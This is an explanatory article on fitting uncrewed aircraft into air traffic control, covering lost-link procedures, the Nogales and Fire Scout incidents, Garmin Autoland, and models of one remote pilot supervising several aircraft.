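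The pilot also sets the transponder to code 7600, which marks a radio failure on the controller's screen. The controller knows the same rule and can work out the route, the altitudes and the rough arrival time without hearing from the aircraft. The FAA's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure* advises pilots that controllers will assume they are following section 91.185, though a pilot may depart from it in an emergency. The FAA's order for controllers describes their service as "based on anticipated pilot actions", and the controller moves other aircraft out of the way.

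When the control link is lost, the remote pilot cannot fly the aircraft but can usually telephone the controller, whereas a pilot whose radio fails can still fly but cannot talk to the controller. On a clear day, a crewed aircraft with a failed radio may land at any suitable airport. An uncrewed aircraft that loses its link has nobody on board to look for an airport and decide to land there, so it should keep to its stored plan, which makes its path a little easier for the controller to predict.

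### A lost link, step by step

*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, traces how the radio-failure rule became a lost-link procedure. A 2020 working paper for an ICAO panel adapted the rule so that controllers could predict what the aircraft would do. In 2023 RTCA published DO-400, which gives American guidance for each phase of flight from taxi to landing. Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* noted that the FAA would still have to consider DO-400 before it became official. Meanwhile, the FAA was writing a separate procedure for each aircraft into lengthy waivers.

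| Stage | The aircraft | The remote pilot | The controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link fades and a timer runs | Keeps to its last clearance | Tries to restore the link | May not know yet |
| The timer runs out | Sends code 7400 | Telephones the controller | Looks up the stored plan |
| Waiting period | Usually stays on its present route | Tries another link or ground station | Moves traffic out of the way |
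| Stored route | Continues, diverts or holds, as planned | Keeps trying, reports by telephone | Keeps the path clear |
| The link returns | Accepts commands again | Agrees the next step with the controller | Issues a new clearance |
| The link does not return | Lands, or ends the flight at a chosen place | Tells the controller what to expect | Keeps the runway or area clear |

In all of these stages, the software follows a route that the operator chose before take-off, normally with the FAA's approval.

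A control link can fail gradually, so someone has to define how long an interruption must last before the link counts as lost. The 2020 working paper proposes 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and 240 seconds elsewhere. An aircraft covers a mile and a quarter in 30 seconds at 150 knots, and nearly eleven miles in 240 seconds at 160 knots. A shorter timer would warn the controller sooner, but it would also start the lost-link procedure during brief dropouts caused by weather or turbulence. The FAA's *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019), written by an advisory committee of industry and government members, recommended such timers for each phase of flight and called for more research on how long they should be.

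When the timer runs out, the aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) reserved that code for lost links, though it warned controllers that some aircraft, such as the Global Hawk surveillance aircraft, would keep sending 7600. The radar screen then shows "LLNK" or "LL", according to a copy of the current controllers' order, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*. Other countries are only now adopting the code. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Summary of Amendments Amendment 92 to Annex 10 Vol IV* (2026) lists 7400 among changes to the international standards dated June 2026, and the UK CAA (2026), Britain's regulator, added it to its requirements for air traffic services from 7 May.

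The waiting period that follows gives the controller time to find the plan and move other aircraft. The aircraft may then continue to its destination, divert, or fly to a holding point. The FAA's committee proposed special holding points for uncrewed aircraft, away from those that other traffic uses. In American military tests between 2012 and 2015, an aircraft that could land itself waited at a holding point for a set time, then flew an approach and landed. An aircraft that could not land itself waited until somebody solved the problem.

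If the link comes back, the remote pilot and the controller must agree on a new clearance before the aircraft leaves its stored route, because the controller has been arranging traffic around that route. This applies even if the pilot only wants to resume the old flight plan.

If the link is not restored, an arriving aircraft under DO-400 flies to the end of its last clearance, or completes its published arrival route if it is already on one. It then goes to the starting point of the approach in its flight plan, flies the approach and lands. This last step depends on a landing system, and none was certified for routine uncrewed use when Sakakeeny's team wrote. For aircraft that cannot land on their own, and for flights where recovery is not feasible, the FAA requires the plan to include termination points, which are places chosen beforehand where the operator would deliberately end the flight.

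### What the controller knows beforehand

Under the FAA's 2016 notice, a lost-link plan should include at least the route, the points where the aircraft will circle, the altitudes, communication arrangements and termination points. The FAA's *14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations*, part of the order that governs its facilities, requires operators to put their lost-link procedure in their certificate of authorisation, the agency's written approval for an operation. Controllers must have the information "in its simplest form". The supervisor should make sure, where possible, that the controller has a way to contact the remote pilot.

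The 2019 committee wanted every flight plan to carry the telephone number of the ground station. Radio often wouldn't help, because the failed link usually carries the remote pilot's voice too. With the number, a controller who sees transponder code 7400 can call the remote pilot and ask what the aircraft is about to do, how much fuel it has and whether anyone expects to regain the link. The remote pilot can't carry out instructions while the link is down, so if the controller asks for a turn, the pilot has to answer "unable".

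Controllers seem to care more about knowing the plan than about which plan it is. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, report this from earlier FAA discussions with controllers, who wanted a few standard procedures instead of one for each operator. The team then put lost-link routes into the kind of published arrival and departure procedures that controllers already use. Ten controllers, working in pairs, handled simulated aircraft that lost their links on departure, on arrival and in cruise, and rated the procedures effective. The researchers concluded that procedures might need to differ between airports but should be consistent at each one. The remote pilots kept their normal voice contact, so the simulation did not test a lost link combined with a loss of radio contact.

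### A predictable route can still be a bad one

Sakakeeny and colleagues tested how the standard arrival procedure would affect real traffic around Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, a cargo hub close to the much larger Dallas-Fort Worth International. They simulated uncrewed Cessna Caravans arriving from four cities on nine routes, with eleven flights per route, ten minutes apart. The simulation also replayed about 4,700 flights recorded on the morning of 18 January 2022.

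Because the recorded aircraft could not react, the team counted how many came within 1,000 feet vertically and three nautical miles horizontally of each Caravan. This count was a rough guide to how many aircraft a controller or another pilot would have had to move.

| Arriving from | Continues on its flight plan | Follows the standard lost-link procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Lubbock | 3 | 3 |
| Austin | 2 | 3 |
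| Little Rock | 3 | 3 |
| Shreveport | 5 | 6 |

These are medians, and individual flights ranged from none to eight. The Shreveport flights fared worst because the procedure sends the aircraft in a straight line from the south-east to the start of the approach in the north-west, which takes it over Dallas-Fort Worth International. Even a controller who could predict that path perfectly would have to clear a corridor through some of the busiest airspace in the country. When the researchers sent these flights around the outside of the area instead, the median fell from six to three.

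The simulation covers one morning at one airport and assumes that the link never returns. It also treats a light aircraft flying by eye as equal to an airliner, although the controller may be unable to direct the light aircraft. Still, the simulation is a good reason to check each stored route against the traffic it will cross, and perhaps to store different routes for different times of day.

### If the link fails on final approach

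The timer and the landing clearance interact awkwardly near the runway. In the earlier example, suppose the uncrewed cargo aircraft is approaching a towered airport behind a small trainer at 90 knots, covering three quarters of a mile every 30 seconds. It goes around if it has no landing clearance at its decision point, one mile from the runway.

| Link fails | Timer runs out | Time left to the threshold when code 7400 appears |
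|---|---|---|
| 3 miles out | 2.25 miles out | 90 seconds |
| 1.5 miles out | 0.75 miles out | 30 seconds |
| 0.5 miles out | After the aircraft has crossed the threshold | None |

With 90 seconds' notice, the tower controller can stop anyone from entering the runway and hurry a taxiing aircraft off it, but cannot remove a trainer with a burst tyre. With 30 seconds, the controller may have only just read the code. The remote pilot could telephone before the timer runs out, but dialling and explaining would take up much of that time.

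Continuing to land has clear advantages. The aircraft is lined up, everybody expects it on that path, and a landing ends the problem in a minute or two. Going around puts an aircraft that nobody can command into the departure traffic, and it will still have to land later, with less fuel and possibly still no link to the remote pilot.

The approach clearance already covers the go-around, though, and going around gives the tower time to clear the runway. If the stored plan then has the aircraft hold for ten minutes before a second approach, the tower has at least that long, which is enough to tow the trainer away.

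Published guidance tends to favor landing. DO-400 has the aircraft fly the published approach and land. In the FAA committee's example charts, drawn from the military tests, an aircraft that can land itself may continue "after being cleared by ATC", and other aircraft go to the special holding point. Once the link has failed, a new clearance reaches only the remote pilot, who cannot relay it to the aircraft. The aircraft can therefore meet this condition only if it was cleared before the failure or if its onboard software can understand the controller's voice directly.

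An aircraft that loses its link on approach should land if the remote pilot had already entered a landing clearance, because the controller has judged that the runway will be free and knows to keep others off it. Otherwise, it should go around, hold for a time the tower knows in advance, and land from its second approach without waiting for an answer. An aircraft that lost its link an hour earlier can land from its first approach, because the tower has had the whole descent to prepare.

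This rule still leaves a risk. If the trainer bursts its tyre after the controller has cleared the cargo aircraft, the controller can no longer cancel the clearance. Only equipment on the cargo aircraft that detects a blocked runway would prevent a collision. The American practice of clearing a second aircraft to land before the first is down increases that risk, so a controller might reasonably avoid giving uncrewed aircraft such early clearances.

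### Nogales, 2006: a plan the controllers did not have

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B surveillance aircraft crashed about ten miles north-west of Nogales airport in Arizona, in a sparsely populated area and within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft had a wingspan of 66 feet and could weigh up to 10,000 pounds. US Customs and Border Protection owned it, and a pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from an army airfield at Sierra Vista. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, set out its findings in separate letters to the FAA and Customs and Border Protection.

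The trouble began when the pilot's console at the ground station locked up, and he switched control to the neighbouring console, which normally operated the camera. One of its levers usually adjusted the camera, but controlled the fuel supply when the console was used to fly the aircraft. The pilot did not use the checklist, which would have had him move the lever first, so switching consoles shut off the engine's fuel. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to Customs and Border Protection, he probably could not tell whether the second console was working either, and he started the procedure that put the aircraft into its lost-link mode.

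The aircraft began to fly the stored route, but without engine power it was also gliding down. It had shut off its satellite link and transponder to save its battery. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA, the transponder stopped at about 3:33 am, and the last faint radar returns ended at about 3:39. A minute later the pilot told the Albuquerque centre that he had lost the link. By then the aircraft had dropped below the 14,000 to 16,000 feet reserved for it, and the controllers could not see it on radar. It hit the ground at about 3:50.

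The NTSB attributed the accident to the missed checklist and to the absence of a flight instructor required by the operator's own approval. A perfect lost-link plan would not have kept the aircraft in the air, but the investigation found that the plan was poor and that the controllers did not know what it was. They assumed the aircraft would return to its departure airport, as it had in earlier lost-link events, and had not studied the different route described in the FAA's authorisation. Reading the authorisation would have misled them, because Customs and Border Protection had since changed the route without telling them.

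No one treated the situation as an emergency. The pilot did not declare one or explain where the aircraft would go, and the controller did not ask. The controller thought it was an emergency but left the declaration to his supervisor, who was waiting for the aircraft to land itself at Sierra Vista. The responsible controllers did not know where the aircraft was for nearly three hours, yet they issued no alert for a missing aircraft. The centre's manager later said he had not thought of it as an aircraft accident, because nobody had been on board.

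The stored route was a loop that the aircraft would fly until the link returned or the fuel ran out, and it never led to a safe place to crash. One pilot had also failed to raise the lost-link altitude as the aircraft moved into a new area, not realising that the aircraft would then descend below its protected airspace if the link was lost.

The NTSB made 22 recommendations, including transponders that keep working on battery power, regular meetings between remote pilots and local controllers, and recordings of their telephone calls. The lack of such recordings had hampered the investigation. Some of these measures are now ordinary practice. The FAA's current order requires controllers' managers to make sure their staff know each authorisation, and it calls for conversations with remote pilots to take place on a recorded line when one is available. But code 7400 is useful only while the transponder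 has power, and an engine failure like this one could still cut that power on an aircraft without a suitable backup.

### Fire Scout, 2010: an aircraft that did not follow its plan

At Nogales the aircraft started on its stored route without the controllers knowing. The US Navy had the reverse problem on 2 August 2010 with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter built by Northrop Grumman, on a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The public account comes from Navy statements to the press.

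Operators lost the link to the unmanned Navy helicopter about 75 minutes after take-off. FlightGlobal reported that it should have returned to base, and FLYING's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* that it should have landed. Instead, it flew about 23 miles north-west at 2,000 feet and entered the outer part of the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman saying it was about 40 miles from the city. IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course* reports that the operators regained control after about 30 minutes by switching to another ground station.

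The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedure. It corrected the software, added operating restrictions and, as FlightGlobal reported, resumed flights on 10 October.

No crewed aircraft reported a conflict, but even a controller who knew the stored plan perfectly would have moved traffic away from the wrong place. The FAA therefore has controllers treat an aircraft that deviates from its lost-link procedure as an emergency. Controllers need the stored route at hand to notice the deviation. A lost-link plan also needs testing on the software that will fly it, with the link switched off.

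### Autoland: a landing announced, not requested

Garmin's Autoland, the system that landed the King Air near Denver, is designed for emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when it detects signs that the pilot may be incapacitated. It then takes control and picks an airport without checking with a controller. Garmin says the choice depends on distance, fuel, weather, wind, terrain and runway length, and the runway must have a suitable satellite-guided approach.

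Garmin's Autoland transmits its route and its intention to land to controllers, according to the company's description as summarised in NewsNation's *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport*. The transmissions go one way, so a controller can't ask it to slow down, use another runway or wait for an aircraft that is still on the ground. An aircraft without a landing clearance normally goes around, but Autoland is for a pilot who may be dying or passengers who can't fly, and going around to seek permission would only delay help. The tower's job is to keep the aircraft's path clear.

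The King Air landing in December 2025 was Garmin Autoland's first use in an emergency. The aircraft mistakenly broadcast "pilot incapacitation", which seems to have misled the press, since AVweb headlined its report *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*. The FAA's first statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), was more careful, saying that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the emergency system "was activated".

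The pilots of the King Air put on oxygen masks after the cabin lost pressure (heise online, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*). FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the system started by itself and that the pilots chose to monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. The next day the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough for a crew to fly without cabin pressure (Thurber, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, 2025). By 28 December, American authorities were reviewing the event (Aviation A2Z, *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated*, 2025).

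The landing is therefore evidence that the system can choose an airport, announce itself and land in an actual emergency. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft, built in 1984, had carried the equipment only since February 2025, so the system also worked as a retrofit to an old aircraft. The landing is weaker evidence about an aircraft with no pilot to take over, because two qualified pilots were watching and could have done so.

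The false report of incapacitation did no harm, since controllers would have cleared the way anyway. In another emergency, such a report could do harm, because a controller who believes that nobody on board can respond will not ask the crew about smoke, fuel or a better airport, and rescuers will prepare for the wrong situation. Controllers would get a more accurate picture if the software broadcast only what it can detect, for example that no one has touched the controls.

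### One aircraft at a time

The unrequested landing near Denver was safe mostly because of advance notice. The broadcast came 19 minutes before the landing and named the runway, and the tower kept other traffic out. Two pilots were there in case the software failed. At Nogales and in Maryland, the notice was missing or wrong, and luck played a larger part. The Predator B came down in a sparsely populated area, and no crewed aircraft reported a conflict with the Fire Scout.

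None of these cases involved a second aircraft with the same problem at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that an uncrewed aircraft loses its link beyond recovery once in 1,000 flight hours. With 20 such aircraft in the air at any time, this would happen somewhere in the country every 50 hours, and with 1,000 it would happen every hour. If each loss required 19 minutes of cleared airspace, some tower would be clearing airspace nearly a third of the time.

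Several aircraft might also lose their links at once, because a broken satellite service or ground network would cut off every aircraft that relied on it. Ten aircraft sent to one holding point and stacked 1,000 feet apart would fill 9,000 feet of altitude. If they landed ten minutes apart, the last would land 90 minutes after the first and would need enough fuel to wait. The controller could not rearrange the queue, so each aircraft would need its own altitude and time to leave the hold stored before the failure. The FAA's committee reported that early walkthroughs had pointed to possible problems when several aircraft have to hold near an airport. The military's flight tests were encouraging but used only a few aircraft.

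Two aircraft under Autoland would raise a similar problem if both chose the same runway, since neither could take an instruction to wait. This is unlikely while the system is used only in rare emergencies, but it would matter much more if operators used the same one-way method for ordinary lost links.

An aircraft that could understand the controller's voice over VHF would remove much of the difficulty, because the controller could still turn it, slow it down or send it around after the control link had failed. Until software can do that reliably, the controller can learn more than what is in the stored plan only by speaking to the remote pilot by telephone. Lacher (2025), in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, lists lost links among the challenges that need further study before one remote pilot can routinely supervise several aircraft.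 With one pilot supervising several aircraft, a single ground-station failure could leave that pilot with several calls to make at once.

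## Fewer requests: one pilot with several aircraft, and permission given in advance

A remote pilot with several aircraft can have several calls to answer at once even when every control link is working. Companies planning to fly uncrewed cargo aircraft and air taxis want multi-aircraft operations, in which a few remote pilots are responsible for a larger number of aircraft, because a pilot for every aircraft is expensive and limits how fast a fleet can grow. Software can do most of the flying, but the remote pilot still has to request and accept clearances by voice and can hold only one conversation at a time.

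### Several controllers, one remote pilot

A remote pilot might be handling three cargo aircraft, one taxiing at Albuquerque, one cruising over west Texas and one descending towards Fort Worth. Each is on a different frequency with a different controller. People sharing a frequency can hear each other and mostly take turns, but these controllers can't hear one another, so all three may call at once. When the pilot answers one, the other two hear nothing and call again.

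Lacher's white paper, which gathers the ideas of a NASA working group on multi-aircraft operations, lists problems that might arise when one remote pilot handles several aircraft. The pilot might confuse one aircraft or controller with another, or lose track of the traffic around each aircraft. If replies often come late, controllers may leave more room around every uncrewed aircraft, which reduces the traffic their sectors can handle.

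This difficulty mainly affects larger aircraft, which fly under instrument rules and need a controller's clearances. Small delivery drones avoid it by staying low. By November 2024, five American companies were certified to deliver packages in limited areas with several small drones per pilot.

### Twelve air taxis over San Francisco Bay

In September 2022, a NASA experiment tested how well one pilot could manage several aircraft. Twelve licensed pilots, who averaged about 5,000 hours in crewed aircraft, each worked alone, managing four simulated air taxis in some runs and twelve in others. The air taxis flew between San Jose and the San Francisco ferry terminal. Each northbound flight required seven calls to four control towers: a request to depart, two requests to cross airspace on the way, a request to arrive, and three reports that the aircraft had left a tower's airspace.

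With twelve aircraft, the pilots rated their workload close to the top of NASA's standard scale. Wrong call signs and frequencies were common even with four aircraft. Saephan and Sadler later reviewed recordings of the runs flown by voice in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, and found that the pilot left out the readback in 26 of 1,117 exchanges.

Some runs used text messages or a mixture of text and voice. Pilots responded faster by voice but made more errors, and their workload did not differ significantly among voice, text and the mixture. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest difference in workload. Still, the result suggests that text clearances may not solve the problem, because somebody has to read and answer each message.

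### The remote pilot as a queue

The experiment tested only four and twelve aircraft. To estimate the load in between, Saephan and Sadler used a queueing model called M/M/1, in which calls wait their turn for one remote pilot. The two Ms mean that the time between calls and the time needed to handle each one vary randomly, both following exponential distributions, and the 1 refers to the single pilot. In the model, the line can grow to any length, the pilot finishes each call before starting the next, and moving between calls takes no time.

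Let λ be the average number of calls arriving per second and *s* the average length of a call in seconds. Then:

ρ = λ × s

average wait = ρ × s ÷ (1 − ρ)

average number of calls waiting = ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the utilisation, the share of time the pilot spends on calls. The wait grows much faster than the workload because the formula divides by 1 − ρ. If ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the pilot is 1.6 times as busy, but each call waits four times as long.

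Calls in the recordings averaged 14.7 seconds with four aircraft and 13.8 with twelve, since the pilots handled them slightly faster when they were busier. The researchers interpolated the values in between, then simulated 1,000 half-hours of traffic for each number of aircraft to find λ. Each aircraft produced a call about every three and a half minutes.

| Aircraft | Time spent on calls | Average wait before a call starts | Calls waiting, on average | Longest line in the half-hour, on average |
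|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 42% | 10 s | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 68% | 30 s | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s | 3.3 | 5.3 |

Earlier research on people supervising machines found that they perform worse when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. By that standard, one pilot could handle six to ten air taxis. Saephan and Sadler doubt that the range applies directly to this job. Its upper limit also seems too high, because the model counts only radio calls. A pilot who spends 68% of the time talking has little time left for weather, faults and detect-and-avoid alerts, so ten aircraft looks like the maximum and a poor number to aim for.

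Calls also bunch together, which averages don't reflect. In one simulated run with twelve aircraft, the pilot handled calls without a break for eleven and a half minutes. Long queues also formed in some runs where the pilot was less busy overall, when several aircraft reached their reporting points at the same time.

The model exaggerates the waits in one respect. It assumes that call lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many very short calls, a few very long ones, and a standard deviation equal to the average. The recorded calls varied much less, with an average of about 14 seconds and a standard deviation of about 5. The usual correction would cut the 56-second wait to about 32 seconds and shorten the other waits in roughly the same proportion. The time spent on calls would not change.

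### What a five-second pause does

The assumption that a pilot needs no time between calls errs in the other direction, and a small example shows how much it matters. Eight aircraft together produce 0.0388 calls a second, or one every 26 seconds, and each call lasts 14.2 seconds:

ρ = 0.0388 × 14.2 = 0.55

average wait = 0.55 × 14.2 ÷ 0.45 = 17 seconds

Now suppose, for illustration, that the remote pilot needs five seconds before each call to find the right aircraft on the display and remember what it is doing. Each call then takes up 19.2 seconds:

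ρ = 0.0388 × 19.2 = 0.74

average wait = 0.74 × 19.2 ÷ 0.26 = 55 seconds

The pause triples the wait, to about the same as the model's wait for twelve aircraft with no pause. The most aircraft a pilot can handle while staying below 70% falls from ten to seven. At 90 knots, an aircraft covers nearly a mile and a half in 55 seconds. The cargo aircraft that followed a slower trainer towards the runway needed its landing clearance by one mile out, so a remote pilot with that backlog could easily ask too late.

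These results depend as much on how often each aircraft needs a call as on how many aircraft there are. An air taxi that crosses four towers' airspace in one short trip needs far more calls per hour than a freighter cruising over Nevada. A fixed legal limit on aircraft per pilot would therefore fit some operations badly. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, reaches a similar conclusion in *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the summary of its review of British law. It leaves the UK CAA to decide the number case by case.

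### Asking earlier, so that requests don't collide

An operator could also spread its requests out. *Initial Study of Tailored Trajectory Management*, a slide deck by Thipphavong and colleagues, describes a NASA test of this with five simulated uncrewed Caravans flying into Fort Worth Alliance Airport, a cargo hub in Texas. Three came from Austin, one from Lubbock and one from Wichita, about 20 minutes apart. The simulation replayed two and a half hours of recorded traffic around them.

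Software predicted conflicts, in which a Caravan and another aircraft would come closer than the controllers' minimum separation. In the baseline run, which imitated today's practice, a program standing in for the controllers resolved each conflict once it was eight minutes away or less. In four other runs, the operator's program looked 10 to 16 minutes ahead and worked out a change of route, speed or altitude for the operator to request.

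Three times in the baseline run, more than one Caravan was in conflict within the controllers' eight minutes. A single remote pilot might then have two controllers calling about two aircraft. Asking earlier cut these occasions to two in three of the runs, and to one when the software looked furthest ahead and kept the widest spacing. The most crowded occasion involved six other aircraft in the baseline run and three in the others. However, combining the widest spacing with the longest look-ahead also made it harder to find a path free of other traffic.

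These very small numbers come from a simulation of one morning, with no wind, no bad weather and no people taking part, so the reduction in workload is an inference. Real forecasts 16 minutes ahead would sometimes be wrong, and the remote pilot would then ask for a change nobody needed. Looking ahead makes requests less likely to coincide, but the controller must still approve each change.

### Permission from a map

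Removing requests could help much more. Suppose the towers in the air-taxi experiment had agreed in advance to let the aircraft cross their airspace and did not need a report when the aircraft left it. Each flight would then make two calls instead of seven, one to depart and one to arrive. With calls of about 16 seconds, twelve aircraft would occupy the pilot for 27% of the time, and a call would wait about six seconds. These are roughly the model's figures for four aircraft under today's procedures.

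Small drones in the United States already get permission this way through the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability, known as LAANC. It covers flights up to 400 feet in the controlled airspace around airports, and it works as follows:

1. The controllers' facility at each airport divides the surrounding area into a grid and sets a maximum height for each square. The height is low or zero near the runways and rises further out.
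2. The drone's pilot enters the place, time and height of the flight in an app run by a company that the FAA has approved.
3. Software compares the request with the grid and with current airspace restrictions. If the flight fits, the approval comes back almost at once.
4. The controllers receive the details, so they know where drones may be flying.

If a square has a ceiling of 200 feet, the software can approve within seconds a flight at 150 feet. A professional pilot who wants to fly at 300 feet in the same square has to apply for an exception, which a person at the FAA reviews. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority has a similar system that lets certified operators use an app to get automatic approval to fly near some airports with control towers.

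Controllers decide what to allow when they draw the grid. The software only checks each request against it, and the drone's pilot remains responsible for staying within the limits and out of the way of other aircraft.

A grid works because the decision to allow a flight rarely depends on where other aircraft are at that minute. Few crewed aircraft fly below 200 feet two miles to the side of a runway. But permission to land depends on whether the aircraft ahead has left the runway, which a controller can't know the day before. Advance permission can therefore replace many requests to enter or cross airspace, but it can't replace a landing clearance at a busy airport.

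### Keeping drones apart without a controller

LAANC determines whether a drone may fly in a square, but two drones with valid approvals could still collide there. Uncrewed traffic management is meant to prevent this. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1* (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of digital services that operators use to find out when they want the same block of airspace and to resolve the conflict between themselves, often before take-off.

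Suppose one company plans to fly a parcel along a street between 10:00 and 10:05, and another plans to inspect a roof there at 10:03. Each sends its plan to its service provider. The providers compare plans and report the overlap, and the second company moves its flight to 10:06 without involving a controller. Computers can compare thousands of such plans, so the number of flights can grow without adding work for controllers.

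The services can only compare the plans they receive. In the consultation responses published as the Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2026), the British software company D-RisQ objected that booking airspace does not make it safe, because an aircraft outside the system may fly through it, and a power cut on the ground would leave nobody in control. It concluded that safety has to depend on equipment on board. The UK CAA said in its response that detect-and-avoid equipment may matter more than traffic management in uncontrolled airspace, where many aircraft fly without telling anyone. Both objections are sound, but they mainly show that the services need detect-and-avoid equipment as a backup. Resolving most conflicts before take-off still reduces the number that equipment has to handle.

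### The American Part 108 rule

American drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight mostly need individual waivers. The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would replace them with standing rules for drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet. An operator would still need authorisation to fly in the controlled airspace around an airport, and would have to use approved services that check its planned flights against those of other drones.

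The most disputed part of the proposal is the rule on who gives way. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. Drones are usually expected to keep clear of crewed aircraft, and the pilot would have to avoid something that may be too small to see. The drone would still have to yield to these aircraft when they are arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in Class B and C airspace, and over the most densely populated areas.

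The FAA has not finished the rule, which the President ordered it to complete by 1 February 2026. A government shutdown delayed the work, and in January the agency reopened public comment on electronic position broadcasts and right of way. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning on the same matters, specifically how crewed and uncrewed aircraft will communicate and avoid collisions.

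The White House office that reviews regulations received the final text on 10 July and still had it on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. Large changes seem unlikely. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, saying that "what's been out in the public is very much what's coming".

### Flying by visual rules without eyes

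Part 108 would not cover an uncrewed Caravan, because a fully loaded one weighs about six times the rule's weight limit. For aircraft of that size, the group behind Lacher's white paper started from the visual flights that already cross Class E airspace without a clearance. An uncrewed aircraft can't fly this way today, because visual flight rules rely on someone on board looking out.

The group proposes to achieve the purpose of those rules by other means. The aircraft would navigate by satellite and terrain databases, get its weather from data services, and use detect-and-avoid equipment to stay clear of traffic. It would fly at the altitudes that visual flights use, and no controller would separate it from other traffic.

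At present the remote pilot chooses each manoeuvre. Under the group's plan, the software would resolve most conflicts by itself, and the remote pilot would supervise several flights and step in for exceptions.

The group was also interested in flying inside cloud, where visual flights aren't allowed but sensors may still work. This is the weakest part of the idea, because the pilot of an instrument flight in the same cloud has no reason to expect an uncrewed aircraft without a clearance and couldn't see it even if the controller warned of traffic ahead. The group considered giving such flights their own transponder code, requiring radio contact before they enter cloud, or keeping them to clear weather at first. Starting in clear weather seems the obvious choice, because the other pilot could then also see the uncrewed aircraft and avoid a collision.

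An existing American regulation is another obstacle, because it forbids uncrewed aircraft from using ADS-B, the standard equipment for broadcasting an aircraft's position, unless they are on a flight plan and in contact with controllers. The proposed flights would drop that contact, so they would have to switch off the broadcast that makes them easiest to detect.

### Areas that controllers approve beforehand

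Flights that stay in Class E airspace can't reach many places that operators want to serve, so the group also proposed extending the LAANC principle upwards. Controllers could map the parts of Class B, C and D airspace that have little traffic, and software could automatically admit qualified uncrewed aircraft to them. Inside these areas, each aircraft would be responsible for its own separation, as in Class E, and its remote pilot would stay on a frequency where the controller could call if necessary.

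Controllers could close an area to new flights or cancel permission for aircraft that had not yet entered. The group left open what should happen if an instrument flight needs the area while uncrewed aircraft are already inside. A small drone can usually land within a minute or two, but a Caravan needs a runway or other airspace to move to. The controller may have to arrange that by voice, perhaps for several aircraft with the same remote pilot. An operator could reduce that problem by storing an exit route for each area, much as it stores a lost-link route.

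These areas would let aircraft cross busy airspace or use small airfields and heliports within it. They would not cover the main airport's runways, where even a visual flight needs a landing clearance.

### One pilot per aircraft near the airport

For those runways, the group suggested returning to one remote pilot per aircraft. A flight would depart under instrument rules with its own remote pilot, who would talk to the controllers as usual. Once the aircraft was in Class E airspace, the pilot would cancel the instrument clearance and hand it over to a colleague supervising several other aircraft. Before arrival, the aircraft would get a dedicated pilot and an instrument clearance again.

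This looks like the most practical idea because it uses procedures that controllers already know, but it limits the savings. Suppose ten aircraft are each on a one-hour flight and need a dedicated pilot for ten minutes after departure and fifteen before landing. At any moment, about four of them will be in those phases, and the other six can share one pilot. The operator therefore needs about five pilots for ten aircraft, and more if several arrive together. Even if one person could supervise a hundred cruising aircraft, the operator would still need at least four pilots.

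The white paper itself notes that each mid-flight request for an instrument clearance adds to the controller's work, and that many such requests could upset the spacing traffic managers had planned. The dedicated pilot would also take over just as the flight got busy, and would need to know the aircraft's position, fuel and surrounding traffic before speaking to anyone.

### One pilot per control sector

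Under the group's alternative, aircraft would still need clearances, but one remote pilot would handle all the company's aircraft in a single controller's sector, requesting their clearances and listening to a single frequency. When an aircraft crossed into the next sector, the controller and the remote pilot would each hand it to their counterpart there. Simulator staff already work like this when they play the pilots of all the traffic in a trainee controller's sector.

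This removes the worst feature of the three-aircraft example, since a single controller can't call about two aircraft at the same instant. It also lets the remote pilot follow the traffic in one area. But the number of clearances and the wide separations between instrument flights stay the same.

It also needs enough aircraft to reduce the number of pilots. An operator with three aircraft on a route through four sectors would need four remote pilots on duty, one more than if each aircraft had its own. With forty aircraft on the same route, each pilot would have ten. Controllers also split and combine sectors as traffic changes, and may send an aircraft around a storm into a sector where the operator has no pilot on duty. The controller would also hear the same voice answering for several aircraft, which removes one of the cues that help to catch a reply from the wrong aircraft.

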